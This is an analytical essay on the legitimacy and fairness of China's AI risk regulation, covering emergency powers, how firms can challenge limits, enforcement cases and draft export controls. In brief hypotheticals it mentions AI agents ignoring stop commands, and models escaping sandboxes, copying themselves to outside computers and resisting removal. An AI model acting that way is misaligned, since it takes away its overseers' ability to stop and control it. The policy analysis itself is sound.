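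In normal times a government can protect both safety and democratic rights. When it cannot, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because a society has to survive before it can have fair elections or secure rights. He points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when democratic governments postponed elections and restricted movement. He presents his conclusion as a warning that anyone who dislikes authoritarian power should prevent the emergencies that could justify it.

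His argument is about climate change, but parts of it fit AI well. He counts protection from future threats as part of foundational legitimacy, so a government could fail its citizens by letting a preventable danger grow. He also imagines a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" that could strike down harmful legislation. A similar body for AI might veto the release of a model the government wanted to approve.

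Mittiga suggests several limits on emergency power. A Chinese order to stop AI development would have to meet all of them:

- Necessity. No other workable option could deal with the crisis in time. If a narrower order or a voluntary pause would be enough, the government should use that.
- A reasonable chance of success. Officials would need evidence that the order would reduce the danger. Test results or a serious near miss could provide some, but a country's record of economic growth could not.
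- Proportionality. The order should cover only the relevant activities and go no further than the crisis requires. It might halt the training of one kind of model, but it could not excuse arresting people who criticised the halt.
- A time limit. The government should return to normal procedures when the threat has passed.

The necessity condition is hard to meet for a whole system of government. Mittiga notes that almost every state, including democracies, already has legal provisions for emergency rule. An elected government can therefore act quickly without permanently giving up elections. ZNetwork's *Eco-authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy*, a reply to his article, accepts his distinction between the two levels of legitimacy but argues that the climate crisis calls for more democracy.

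Who caused the danger may also matter. Mittiga discusses Chile in October 2019, when the government responded to protests over a metro fare increase with martial law. He denies that the emergency justified those measures, partly because the government's actions were the real source of the threat. China's position is different because companies and governments in several countries are driving AI development. But a state that calls AI innovation its "first priority" may be helping to create the emergency it would later invoke.

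Mittiga argues that a government may lose its legitimacy by failing to act on climate change, but that a fully authoritarian regime like China's does not gain legitimacy through climate action alone. He allows that this could change if preventing collapse required abandoning liberal democracy. The same asymmetry should hold for AI. A state might have to draw a risk line to be legitimate, but it could draw a good one and still not be legitimate.

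He also leaves open whether people have a duty to obey a legitimate government. Estlund's work answers that question for short emergencies. He imagines a flight attendant who tells a passenger to help with the injured after a crash. The passenger never agreed to take her orders, but refusing to accept her direction would be wrong, and Estlund thinks this is enough to give her authority over him. An AI company ordered to shut down a model during a spreading attack would be in much the same position. The attendant's authority ends when the injured are safe, however well she performed.

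### Who decides when the emergency is over?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, defined the sovereign as the one who decides on the exception, the moment when normal rules stop applying. He thought liberal democracies were weak because nobody clearly held that power. Mittiga answers that modern democracies do provide for emergencies, though many leave the triggers and the powers vague. He points out that in the Roman Republic, the Senate had to review and renew a dictator's powers regularly. He also notes that the threat of terrorism has kept the United States in a continuous state of emergency since 2001.

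China's constitution allows the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, to declare a state of emergency nationwide or in a whole province. The State Council can declare one in part of a province. Neither body is independent of the party leadership. The same leaders could therefore announce a danger, choose the response and decide when the danger had passed. They could also act without a declaration, as they did during the pandemic.

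Technical experts do have a special role in part of this decision. If an emergency legally began when a model copied itself to outside computers and resisted removal, specialists would be the right people to establish whether that had happened. But it would again be a moral question whether the remaining danger justified another three months of lost medical research. A fair procedure could let experts establish the facts and let a separate body, which had not issued the order, decide whether to renew it.

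Ending an AI emergency is harder than ending a flood emergency, because officials cannot see when the danger has passed. If they had to prove that it was gone, they might never be able to lift an order to stop training. An order could instead expire after 90 days unless officials produced new evidence of danger, such as test results. But it could then lapse while a real but poorly understood threat remained, so the standard for renewing it would have to be well below proof.

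Most AI risk lines are not meant for emergencies. Before developers spend years and large sums on a model, they need to know which abilities would prevent its release, and they need the answer to stay reasonably stable. A limit that served this purpose would have to last as long as companies kept building more capable systems. An emergency power that lasted that long would be the normal way of governing AI, and the state would have to justify it by the standards of normal times.

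## Can the limits bind firms fairly without elections or independent courts?

Chinese regulators can make AI companies obey a limit, but the companies have only a limited opportunity to show that it is wrong. Large developers can influence a limit while experts are drafting it. Any company can challenge a penalty in court, but it cannot ask the court to strike down the general rule behind it. The state has not clearly applied any published AI limit to its army or to the models that its laboratories keep for internal use.

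A gang and a fire department can both force a restaurant to close, but the owner has a reason other than fear to accept the fire department's order if the department published its rules in advance, inspected the kitchen and would listen if its inspector had made a mistake. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rulers who want obedience must publish clear rules in advance, keep them fairly stable, ask for nothing impossible and apply the rules as written. Raz answered that a legal system could do all this and still be unjust, just as a knife can be sharp and still be used for murder. Fuller's conditions are therefore only a minimum for fairness. A state can meet most of them without elections, but companies cannot count on officials to apply the rules as written unless someone outside the officials' organisation can overrule them.

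### Before a limit becomes final

Suppose the mandatory standard on agent safety that China is drafting bans the release of any AI agent that ignores a stop command even once in 100 trials. A developer's agent fails one trial because, before stopping, it closes a valve that would have flooded a factory if left open. The developer's engineers think the test penalises the safer behaviour.

Their best chance to say so is during drafting. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the recommended standard on generative AI services, lists 41 drafting organisations. More than half are companies, including DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei. The list also includes a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, but not ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot or Z.ai. A company that helps draft the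 standard can explain the valve before anyone fixes the number, while one that doesn't may have to pass a test its competitors helped to write. The list does not show who proposed which requirement or how the drafters settled their disagreements.

Companies without a seat can comment on a published draft. In its notice on draft rules for human-like AI companions, the CAC invited comments by email or letter from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. Drafts can change a lot at this stage. The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could promise. The final version, three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy. It also added the exemption for models not offered to the public. The CAC did not publish the comments with its answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting mistakes or giving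 way to pressure.

Some of that pressure is private. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, calls Chinese regulators parochial. If each agency puts its own mission first, a developer that cannot persuade the CAC might try MIIT, which wants a strong AI industry, or a city government that wants its local company to succeed. Zhang has also warned that persistent lobbying by technology companies could lead to regulatory capture, where regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. Lobbying might well protect the engineers from a bad test, but it would work just as well for a company whose model was dangerous.

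### Challenging a penalty

Suppose the standard takes effect unchanged, the developer releases the agent anyway, and the CAC fines the developer and orders it to withdraw the agent. The developer can ask for administrative reconsideration, in which officials review whether the decision was appropriate as well as lawful, so they could consider the valve. But because the CAC is a national body, the developer has to apply to the CAC itself. If it loses, it can sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling.

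A lawsuit would come under the National People's Congress's *Administrative Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2017)* (2017), better known in English as the Administrative Litigation Law. Companies can sue over fines, suspensions and revoked licences. The agency has to prove it had evidence and a legal basis, and the court can cancel its decision for weak evidence, a procedural violation, abuse of power or obvious unfairness. So if the CAC had tested the wrong version of the agent, the developer should win.

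The objection about the valve is harder to bring, because it concerns the rule itself.

| What the developer disputes | Can a court consider it? |
|---|---|
| A fine based on a test of the wrong model | Yes |
| An agency document below the level of a formal rule | Only as part of a suit over a specific decision, and only for lawfulness |
| A formal CAC rule, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI | Companies cannot sue over it or request a review of it |
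| A State Council regulation | Companies cannot sue over it or request a review of it |
| A state act of national defence or diplomacy | No |

If a court finds a lesser document unlawful, it disregards the document in that case and sends suggestions to the agency that wrote it. The document stays in force for everyone else. Chinese courts have often avoided such reviews. A threshold can also be lawful but badly chosen, so a judge might never reach the engineers' argument.

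Suing does not normally suspend the order either. Reconsideration can take 60 days, a first trial six months and an appeal three months, so a developer could have to keep its product off the market for eleven months even if it wins. A judge may suspend an order that would cause irreparable loss, but not if the suspension would harm the public interest. This caution is reasonable for catastrophic risk, but it makes a quick decision more important, and China has no special fast procedure for disputes about AI tests.

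Several points of law remain unsettled:

- The statute does not say whether a technical standard is a document that courts may review, although regulators rely on TC260's standards when they register models.
- Registration is officially a filing and not a licence, so a company that the CAC turns away may be unable to use the provision on refused licences.
- Companies can sue administrative agencies but not Party organs, and the CAC's staff serves as both.
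- Under the Data Security Law, the decision in a data security review is final. If the CAC handled a dangerous model through such a review, the developer would probably have no case to bring.

The uncertainty can also favour a developer. The 2023 measures exempt models not offered to the public, so it is unclear which law would let the CAC halt training of an unreleased model. A company that sued over such an order could argue that the agency had exceeded its authority. An order to stop training may be the most useful limit on loss of control, but it would currently have one of the weakest legal bases.

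China can also review rules outside the courts. Under the chapter on recording and review in the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023), ministries send their rules to the State Council, which can change or cancel them, and companies can suggest that a rule conflicts with higher law. The procedure can matter, since a similar review by the legislature helped end a form of detention for sex workers in 2019. But reviewers look mainly for conflicts with higher law, and until China passes an AI law, very little higher law covers catastrophic risk, so a bad threshold has little to conflict with.

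### How regulators enforce AI duties

The CAC exercises most of its control before a service launches. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counted 72 more for March and April, for a total of 868. The CAC publishes a list of the services that pass but not of those it rejects, so other developers cannot learn from the refusals.

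The safety tests for a filing are fairly concrete. Besides the 90 percent pass rate for answers, the 2025 standard calls for developers to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing hard and updating their models often.

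After a service launches, regulators can issue warnings, impose fines or take it offline. In December 2025 a district internet regulator in Chongqing penalised an AI platform whose chat function had produced prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance services for failing to label AI-generated content properly. AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* reports that the CAC summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalised the people responsible, but gave no details of the penalties.

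The CAC published further cases on 15 September, which HexCode (2026) summarises in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*. Regulators ordered a Sichuan company to take its chat and image program offline because it lacked labels and had not completed a security assessment. A Jiangsu company had resold access to other companies' models, also without an assessment. Regulators warned it, ordered it to correct the problem and took stricter action against the staff responsible, but HexCode mentions no order to take its websites offline. The Sichuan company's labelling violation may explain the difference, but a third company would find it hard to predict its own penalty from these two cases.

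Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that, by early September, regulators in a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors.

Published fines for AI cases can be small. National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) reports a fine of 5,000 yuan (about $700) for a company that used DeepSeek's name and logo to sell its own software. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious breaches. A large developer could still treat a fine of that size as a business cost, but losing the right to offer a service would harm it far more.

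These cases show that Chinese regulators can act against both small resellers and one of the country's largest technology companies. They are weaker evidence of how regulators would handle catastrophic risk, because they all concern content, labels, missing assessments or unfair competition. No regulator in these cases stopped a model because of a dangerous capability.

### Leniency followed by a crackdown

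Angela Zhang describes Chinese regulation as a "dynamic pyramid", whose features she explained to Tech Policy Press as hierarchy, volatility and fragility. In her account, power is concentrated in a few top leaders, who chronically lack information about what happens below them. While they favour an industry, agencies hesitate to restrain it and problems build up. When the problems become too obvious to ignore, the leaders change course and the agencies rush to enforce. Companies rarely resist, she says, while the public has to complain loudly before top leaders hear them.

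DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021. The CAC opened a cybersecurity review two days later, and by 4 July it had ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. News reports at the time said the CAC had urged the company to delay the sale, but no published rule required a review before a foreign listing until February 2022. DiDi left the New York exchange in June 2022, when its shares, sold at $14, were worth little more than $2. The next month the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for mishandling personal data. The app returned to the stores in January 2023.

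The CAC listed 16 violations, which may well have deserved a heavy penalty. But it kept other findings secret on grounds of national security, and two of the three laws it cited had come into force after the review began. DiDi publicly accepted the decision, but by Fuller's standard its treatment was unfair even if it was guilty, because it could not have worked out from published rules what would happen to it.

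The crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 wiped out more than $1 trillion in market value, according to Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*. Zhang says it produced few if any benefits, damaged investors' confidence and seems to have left the dominant companies even more secure. The interviewer in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* notes her view that regulators have since been lax about AI to give Chinese companies an advantage. If the pattern she describes holds, a serious AI accident could lead to a sudden shutdown of harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

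Unpredictability also gives companies less reason to make their models safe. Suppose it costs 100 million yuan to bring a model within a published risk line, and there is a 20 percent chance of a crackdown that would cost the company 1 billion. If staying within the line fully protects the company, the safety work saves it an average of

*0.20 × 1,000 million = 200 million yuan*,

so the work is worth doing. Now suppose that officials in a crackdown also punish companies for things that no rule mentioned, and that the safety work lowers the chance of punishment only from 20 to 14 percent. The average saving falls to

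*0.06 × 1,000 million = 60 million yuan*,

and a company that cares only about money will skip the work. The punishment is equally harsh in both cases, but it encourages safety only if companies can avoid it by following the rules.

### The dispute over raw milk

China's milk standards show how hard it can be to tell whether companies have weakened a safety limit. In 2008 authorities discovered that suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so that it would pass protein tests. Six babies died and about 300,000 became ill. In March 2010 the Ministry of Health of the People's Republic of China issued a new mandatory standard, *National food safety standard Raw Milk* (2010). It allowed up to 2 million bacteria per millilitre, while the old limit is usually given as 500,000. It also lowered the minimum protein content from 2.95 to 2.8 grams per 100 grams.

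Wei Ronglu, a regional dairy association official who had helped to draft the standard, said that experts and officials had agreed on the stricter figures. He said in Shine's *Dairy firms accused of setting low standards* that he had no idea when or why someone changed them. Wang Dingmian, who led the dairy association in Guangzhou, said in The Cattle Site's *China Dairy Has Lowest Quality Standards* that the dairy companies Mengniu and Yili had drafted the revised standards. European rules allowed only 100,000 bacteria per millilitre.

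The head of a dairy association in Inner Mongolia, where several large dairy companies are based, defended the new limits, saying stricter ones would force 70 percent of China's dairy farmers to throw away milk or even sell cows, according to eFeedLink (2011). The Health Ministry denied giving way to the industry. It pointed out that the old standard had four grades, from 500,000 to 4 million bacteria, as FoodNavigator's *Chinese dairy standards under fire* (2011) reports. The new limit therefore allowed four times as many bacteria as the best old grade but half as many as the worst.

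The ministry may have had good reasons. Small farmers would have suffered under a stricter limit, and a protein minimum they could not reach might have tempted some to cheat again. But that was a decision about how much risk to accept for the sake of farmers' incomes, and the ministry had not explained it even to Wei, who had helped with the drafting. Without a record of who changed the figures and why, outsiders could not tell whether the change was a sensible compromise or a favour to the industry. The dispute also disrupted a wider effort to clean up China's food standards, according to Dialogue Earth.

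An AI threshold could change in the same way between an expert draft and the final text. The public would be in an even weaker position than it was with milk, because any competent laboratory can count bacteria, while only a few organisations can test whether a model helps people make weapons. TC260 could avoid much of the suspicion by publishing each threshold change and the reason for it.

### Can the state bind itself?

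A state strong enough to enforce any rule can also break its own, which political scientists and economists call a commitment problem. In a 1989 article, Douglass North and Barry Weingast illustrated it with English kings, who had trouble borrowing because they sometimes refused to repay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament could stop the Crown from breaking its promises, so lenders became willing to lend it much more.

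The party-state faces this problem with AI because it promotes, funds, uses and regulates the technology. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 registered models, 30 percent of the national total, as a success for its industry. Registration is supposed to be a safety check, but here cities also compete on it. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's notice *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) offers companies vouchers for computing power, model use and training data. The police also use AI, and Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's *重庆市2025年度优秀人工智能应用场景案例公示名单* lists a district police bureau's "AI digital police" project among outstanding uses of the technology.

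A state laboratory that offers a chatbot to the public has to follow the same 2023 measures as a company, but the measures do not apply to a model it keeps for internal research. The army is even harder to bind, because the Standardization Law leaves military standards to separate rules made by the State Council and the Central Military Commission, and courts cannot hear cases about acts of national defence. Xi chairs both that commission and the Party body above the CAC, so he could order soldiers and civilian developers to respect the same line. He could also withdraw the order at any time, and nobody could challenge that in court.

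China has publicly accepted at least one limit on military AI. In November 2024, Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No outside inspector can check whether either military keeps this promise.

Exempting the state would weaken the best argument for binding companies, which is that a common limit lets competitors pause together. If private developers stopped while a military laboratory continued, they would lose progress without getting the safety that the pause was supposed to provide. They might reasonably conclude that the limit was meant to help the state catch up.

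The best evidence that the party-state can restrain itself is the nuclear slowdown after Fukushima, because the developers it held back were state-owned. But leaders did this by choice, after a disaster that everyone could see. A company deciding whether to trust an AI limit needs to know what leaders would do if a military project looked valuable and the danger was still uncertain.

### The target of 90 percent

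China's new digital development plan covers 2026 to 2030. By the end of 2030, planners want more than 90 percent adoption of new smart devices and agents, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. They do not explain how they calculate the combined figure. The plan also calls for technical assessments of agents and standards for identifying them, and regulators want to keep AI under human control at all times.

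These aims do not have to conflict. Most phones and office assistants could run on models far too weak to cause a catastrophe, so China could probably reach 90 percent under a strict limit on its most capable systems. Widespread use would also produce more reports of small failures if companies had to share them.

The conflict is more likely to come from officials' incentives. Officials have a numerical target and a deadline for adoption, but not for human control. Suppose a provincial official must choose between approving a popular agent now and spending six months testing whether people can always stop it. Approval raises a figure that superiors can see this year. The tests might prevent an accident that probably would not have happened during the official's time in office. Chinese cities falsified pollution readings under similar pressure. The vague definition of adoption also makes it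 easier for officials to choose a convenient way to count it.

Widespread adoption could also make a limit harder to enforce later. If hospitals, factories and government offices all depended on agents built on one model, withdrawing it because it turned out to have a dangerous ability would cause immediate damage. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring important users to keep a working alternative, but they would have to do so before those users became dependent.

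### What could take the place of courts

Defenders of the Chinese system can reasonably say that it has strengths many regulators would envy. It can act against powerful companies, as it did with DiDi and ByteDance, and with Alibaba, which the market regulator fined 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for making merchants sell only on its platform. It also consults many experts and revises its texts quickly, producing three versions of the AI safety framework in just over two years. If the engineers were right about the valve, TC260 might correct the test before a court elsewhere had finished hearing the case.

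The power to punish Alibaba does not show that a particular punishment is fair, and consultation helps mainly those whom officials decide to consult. The ability to change rules quickly is the strongest of these replies, because limits on fast-moving technology will often need correction. But a regulator could use the same ability to favour a particular company, and developers need some stability in the rules to plan a model that takes a year to build.

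Chinese courts already decide difficult AI cases between private parties, which weakens another possible defence, that judges know too little about AI to review risk limits. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user whose chatbot had given him a wrong university address and promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The lawyer Ivy Liang explains that courts now ask whether the provider was at fault. A judge reviewing a risk limit would need to ask only whether the regulator had evidence, followed its own procedure and treated similar companies alike, and would not have to design a better test. But Chinese courts lack the authority to ask these questions about general rules.

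Some substitutes for judicial review already exist. The CAC publishes major draft rules, accepts comments and describes selected penalties. TC260's standards list their drafters, and local governments must have reconsideration committees that include outside experts, although these only advise. Companies cannot count on regulators to answer their comments in writing, give reasons for each threshold or publish refusals of registration. China also has no independent technical body that hears appeals from developers who fail a safety test. CAICT has the skill to repeat a test, but it belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry.

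China uses independent technical review in medicine. When a patient and a hospital disagree about a medical accident, they can take the case to a panel run by a medical association, and both sides help choose its experts at random from a pool. A similar panel for AI could repeat the agent's 100 trials within weeks and publish its reasons without revealing the model's weights. It could confirm that the agent closed the valve to prevent a flood and advise TC260 to change the test. It could also find that the agent ignored other stop commands for no good reason, which would give the developer a much weaker excuse for disobeying.

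## Can one state's results justify limits that affect other countries?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes export controls on some of the country's most advanced AI. The controls would affect people abroad who gained little from the Chinese state's record and cannot replace its officials, so results at home do little to justify the controls to them. How much justification a limit needs depends on how it affects those people. A government can usually keep its own technology at home without asking foreigners, but it needs a much stronger justification if it exposes them to a catastrophe or makes them follow its rules.

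### What Announcement No. 48 would control

The announcement would add 40 entries to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) puts 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 require a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The bans fall into four groups, as the law firm Akin describes them in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

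- AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.
- Large models that companies offer as a service after training them on China's "core data", the class of data whose leak would do the gravest harm.
- High-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, such as critical infrastructure or the military.
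- Tools that check whether media are fake, with at least 95 percent accuracy, to deal with risks from data crossing China's border.

The ban on attack tools comes closer to a binding line on dangerous capabilities than anything else China has published. Colville reports that the ban also covers AI that is good at escaping sandboxes and copying itself. But it concerns exports, so a Chinese company could still build such a system and use it in China.

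Companies would need a licence to export several other technologies, including advanced agents, AI chip designs, translation systems for China's minority languages and software that finds security holes. The most far-reaching entry has three thresholds and covers the core technology of large models, such as their weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training.

| Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
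|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ computing operations in training | None released by 20 October; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| A place in the global top ten | Depends on the ranking |

Published accounts disagree about how the thresholds combine. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the entry applies to models that were trained on "important data" (a less sensitive class than core data) and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), which quotes the draft, says any one of the three thresholds is enough. Akin and the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (2026) read the draft the same way.

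Training on important data is a separate ground for requiring a licence. The draft exempts some models if important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of their training data, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the other tests still apply to these models. That caveat would make little sense if a model needed a licence only when it was both very large and trained on important data. So a company that used no important data would still need a licence to export the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, unless it had already made them public.

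The size threshold currently does most of the work, because many Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A common estimate of the computing operations in training is

*C ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens*,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. It would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 175 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters would get there after about 7 trillion.

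The ranking threshold is much harder to apply. ChinaTalk reports that the draft counts overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety and training efficiency, among other measures, but names no ranking body. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, no Chinese model was in the overall top 20 in the week to 22 November. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth for front-end web development, according to the technology site IT Home. A company might therefore need a licence under one list and not under another. Because safety is one of the measures, a company might also need a licence if its model ranked among the ten safest in the world.

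### Registration and open-weight models

The catalogue is still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The duty covers sales of technology to foreigners, licences for use abroad, transfers of ownership or control to a foreign party, and anything else the ministry specifies. It also applies to exports that were already under way. Companies report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue for which the government required registration before settling the list.

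The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wanted to publish the weights of a new model above a threshold would get an "automatic licence". The ministry says companies could in effect export as soon as they report. Colville points out that no procedure for automatic technology licences exists yet, and that the equivalent for goods usually takes up to ten working days. He expects officials to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but the licence would give officials a way to delay or block a release later.

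It is less clear whether a company currently has to register an open release. An open licence lets people abroad use the technology, which seems to match one of the listed triggers. The registration form also includes an item on exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk.

Comments closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still called the 40 entries a draft, and on 20 November Akin described both the list and the scope of registration as unsettled. Companies were therefore registering exports under a list that the ministries could still change.

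### Safety reasons and strategic reasons

According to Xinhua, the ministry says tools that write malicious code could attack sensitive systems and, in the hands of non-state groups, endanger China and humanity as a whole. It says the AI controls will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. This is a good reason to ban exports of attack tools, but a weaker explanation for the controls on large models.

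The top-ten threshold moves when competitors improve, whereas a threshold based on danger would not. If ten foreign models overtake a Chinese model on every list, the Chinese model no longer meets the ranking test, even though its capabilities have not changed. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to IT Home's text of its answers. That makes sense for protecting an industrial lead, but a model that can help someone make a virus is still dangerous after a better one appears.

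The treatment of open weights supports the same conclusion. The ministry's policy would require a licence to run a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but would automatically approve publishing the same model for everyone, including criminals. A regulator worried mainly about misuse would be stricter about publication, because nobody can withdraw the copies. The policy seems more like an attempt to keep the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open models while preventing foreign companies from acquiring the people and technology behind them.

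The AI agent company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, China's planning commission ordered the parties to cancel the deal. ChinaTalk says the registration rule on changes of control effectively turns that decision into a general requirement.

Chinese commentators discuss the strategic aims openly. Nanfengchuang describes a new stage of AI governance that puts "technology sovereignty" first, and the Hong Kong news site HK01 says the controls protect strategic assets and give China bargaining power against American restrictions. The controls have precedents in other industries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University centre, interprets the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that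 China was confident of its lead. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

A limit can serve an industry and still make people safer. A useful test is whether officials concerned only with safety would have written the same rule. They probably would have banned exports of the attack tools, but they would not have used a top-ten ranking.

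### Three effects on people abroad

A limit can stop people abroad from using a technology. Suppose a hospital in Kenya uses a restricted Chinese model to read scans. The ministry's proposed controls exclude remote access, apps and small versions that run on a user's own device, so they do not affect the hospital if it uses the model over the internet. If patient data cannot leave the hospital and it needs the full model on its own servers, the Chinese supplier needs a licence. The hospital would lose something valuable if the ministry refused, but China does not normally owe it the technology. Its complaint would be stronger if it had already built its service around the model and the ministry cut off updates without warning.

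A line that is too loose may also endanger people abroad, even if the model is never exported. A model that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou, for example, could attack computers in Nairobi. The people affected would face a risk that someone else imposed on them, which is more serious than missing a benefit.

Governments have a built-in reason to set such lines too loosely. Suppose the benefits of a model stay in China, while a catastrophe would hit people everywhere equally. China has about 17 percent of the world's population, so a government that counted only its own citizens would count 17 percent of the expected deaths. It would tolerate a yearly probability of catastrophe about

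*1 / 0.17 ≈ 6*

times as high as a government that counted everyone. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's population, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 24. The bias shrinks when foreigners share the benefits, as they do when a company gives a useful model away.

International law already treats harm that crosses borders as more than a domestic matter. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. Catastrophic AI risk is less certain than visible smoke damage, but the same reasoning supports a duty on China and every other AI power to control dangerous developers in its territory. The reasoning does not give any of them authority over people in other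 countries.

The third effect is having to follow a foreign standard. A Brazilian company that sells an agent in China must meet China's mandatory standards there, which is no more objectionable than following local traffic laws. It is more objectionable if Brazilian developers have to meet Chinese standards at home because their suppliers, customers and testing laboratories all use them. No Brazilian institution would have chosen those rules. The safety rules could also come with political ones, as they do in the Chinese standard for chatbots.

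China's economic growth and safer flying give foreigners some evidence of the state's competence, but not of whether it will consider their interests. Its conduct towards other countries is better evidence of that. China told foreign airlines little about the cause of the MU5735 crash. Colville blames slow licensing by the commerce ministry for the severe rare-earth shortages that followed China's export controls of April 2025. An importer that went through those shortages has reason to doubt the ministry's promises about AI licences.

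### Buchanan and Keohane's test

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test for international authority in their 2006 article *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They were thinking of bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund. These bodies make rules for many countries without a world electorate, so an ordinary democratic standard would condemn all of them. Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard that was demanding enough to exclude bad institutions but did not require perfect justice. Its main conditions are these:

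1. Democratic consent. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. An authoritarian government's consent carries less weight, because it does not show what the people it rules would accept.
2. Minimal moral acceptability. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights.
3. Comparative benefit. It must provide benefits that people could not get otherwise, and its claim weakens if a clearly better alternative is available at a reasonable cost.
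4. Institutional integrity. Its conduct must not differ grossly from its stated procedures and goals.
5. Accountability. Outsiders must have enough reliable information to judge it, and people must be able to challenge its aims and the terms on which it answers for them.

Results enter this test mainly through comparative benefit, so even an outstanding record would satisfy only part of it.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their test for international institutions, which governments create for a purpose and can usually leave, so it needs some adapting to apply to China. Foreign governments did not create the Chinese commerce ministry and cannot leave it. It would also be odd to require France's consent before China refuses to sell its own software. For a single state, the consent condition makes sense only where a limit governs people abroad or exposes them to serious danger.

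Announcement No. 48 mostly withholds technology, so the lack of foreign consent is not a serious fault in it. It would be a serious fault in a Chinese line that decided how much catastrophic risk the whole world had to bear. No democratic state has agreed to let China make that decision, and Chinese citizens have not voted on it either.

It is unclear whether the moral condition applies to a single rule or to the whole state that makes it. A ban on exporting attack tools violates nobody's basic rights, but the state behind it also does many other things, including detaining dissidents. An international body with a single task has no such other conduct to judge. Judging only the rule seems right when deciding whether to respect one export limit, but a proposal to give the Chinese government lasting authority over AI abroad would require judging the whole state.

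China's controls do poorly on comparative benefit if their purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. They do not restrict American models, and the compute threshold is five times the most compute any Chinese developer was estimated to have used by October. A joint limit with the United States would cover far more of the danger. But such an agreement may not be possible, and a unilateral ban on exporting attack tools is probably better than no ban.

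It is too early to judge integrity, but outside researchers could test the ministry's claim that the controls do not target any country. They could compare how long similar licences take for different destinations and check whether approvals slow down after a diplomatic dispute. The ministry has used export controls selectively before. It put 20 Japanese organisations on a control list in the summer of 2026, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. If licensing decisions for equally risky customers varied with diplomatic relations, the claim to be acting for humanity's safety would look false.

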